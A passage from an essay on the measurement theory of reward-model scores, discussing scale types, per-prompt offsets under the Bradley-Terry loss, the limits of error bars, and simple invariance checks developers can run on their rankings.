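Moffat seems right about spacing. Suppes and Zinnes's definition of an interval scale doesn't require equal spacing, and daily temperatures of 60, 79 and 99 degrees satisfy it. But calling reciprocal rank an interval scale "for those users" assumes that such users exist, which somebody has to check. Until then, the 25 percent measures how much the conclusions depend on the choice of numbers, but it doesn't show that the older conclusions were wrong.

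Ferrante and colleagues also point out that a measure's steps can be equal within each topic but differ in size between topics. Recall, for example, is the share of a topic's relevant documents that a system finds. Finding one more relevant document adds 0.5 if the topic has two but only 0.01 if it has a hundred. Averaging recall over topics therefore resembles averaging rewards over prompts when each prompt's rewards have their own unit.

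Developers of reward models can use the experiment without accepting the remedy. They can rank their systems by mean score, mean standardized score, mean percentile and win rate, and report whether the order changes. If it does, they have to defend one of the measures with evidence about what people value.

### A fitted predictor

Developers fit a reward model to noisy labels without first proving that a scale exists, and the judges' preferences almost certainly violate the multiplication condition. One could object that such a model has no scale type, so there are no admissible transformations under which to check whether a statement stays true.

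This objection fits the operational theory of measurement that Hand describes, in which the procedure that produces a number also defines the quantity. The theory's aim is prediction, which doesn't require understanding the mechanism. Hand gives the example of ranking ten rocks by hardness, numbering them from 1 to 10 and using them to grade other rocks. Comparing the mean hardness of two samples makes no sense on the representational theory, but it does on the operational theory because other researchers can use the same ten rocks and get the same result. By the same reasoning, each response has exactly one score from a given reward model, and the other numbers it might have had are irrelevant.

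But the conclusions then concern that one reward model, while developers usually want to say something about the responses. Hand discusses a parallel problem with measuring hunger by the amount of food an animal eats. The amount has a ratio scale, but its logarithm would be just as good an index of hunger, so the amount is at best an ordinal measure of hunger. Likewise, a reward score is exact as a network's output but much less definite as a measure of quality. Hand also warns that using a proxy as a control mechanism can distort the objective, as with school league tables. Reinforcement learning uses the reward score this way, so good predictions before training don't guarantee good predictions afterwards.

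A version of the invariance test needs no axioms. Velleman and Wilkinson quote the psychologist Louis Guttman, who wrote that data analysis requires no permission, only a loss function to minimize. For a reward model, the loss function determines which changes to the scores matter. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. Within-prompt comparisons therefore can't support a claim that such offsets could reverse. Skalse and colleagues use this criterion. A claim that fails it isn't necessarily meaningless, because other evidence, such as ratings from the pool that a developer wants to filter, may still support it.

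### Undetermined and poorly estimated claims

A claim about reward scores can be in doubt because the data have not yet determined whether it is true, or because it has no fixed truth value. Thinking of reward models as predictors makes it easy to treat both as estimation error, though only the first is.

Suppose 100 judges compare A's and B's responses to prompt 1, and 88 prefer A's. The estimated gap is 2.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.4 to 2.6. With 10,000 judges and the same share, the interval shrinks to between 1.9 and 2.1. The larger sample supports well the claim that the gap exceeds 1.8, which the first 100 judgments supported poorly.

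Collecting more within-prompt judgments doesn't help support the claim that A's response to prompt 1 scores 1.5 points above B's response to prompt 2, because those judgments don't link the two prompts. An anchor could provide that link, but it wouldn't fix the imprecision of a small sample.

Error bars show only how imprecise an average is. Offsets can change system A's average to any value, even if that average is 1.75 over 10,000 prompts with a standard error of 0.02. Retraining with different random seeds isn't a reliable check either, because networks that start from the same pretrained model may learn similar values for an offset that the comparisons don't determine, and different values for a gap that more data would settle.

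A developer can check a claim more directly, without new data, by adding 5 points to every score on half of the prompts and recalculating the result to see whether the claim still holds. Multiplying the scores on those prompts by 3 tests whether the claim also depends on a common unit. A claim that fails the first check needs evidence about the offsets, however many comparisons the reward model was trained on.
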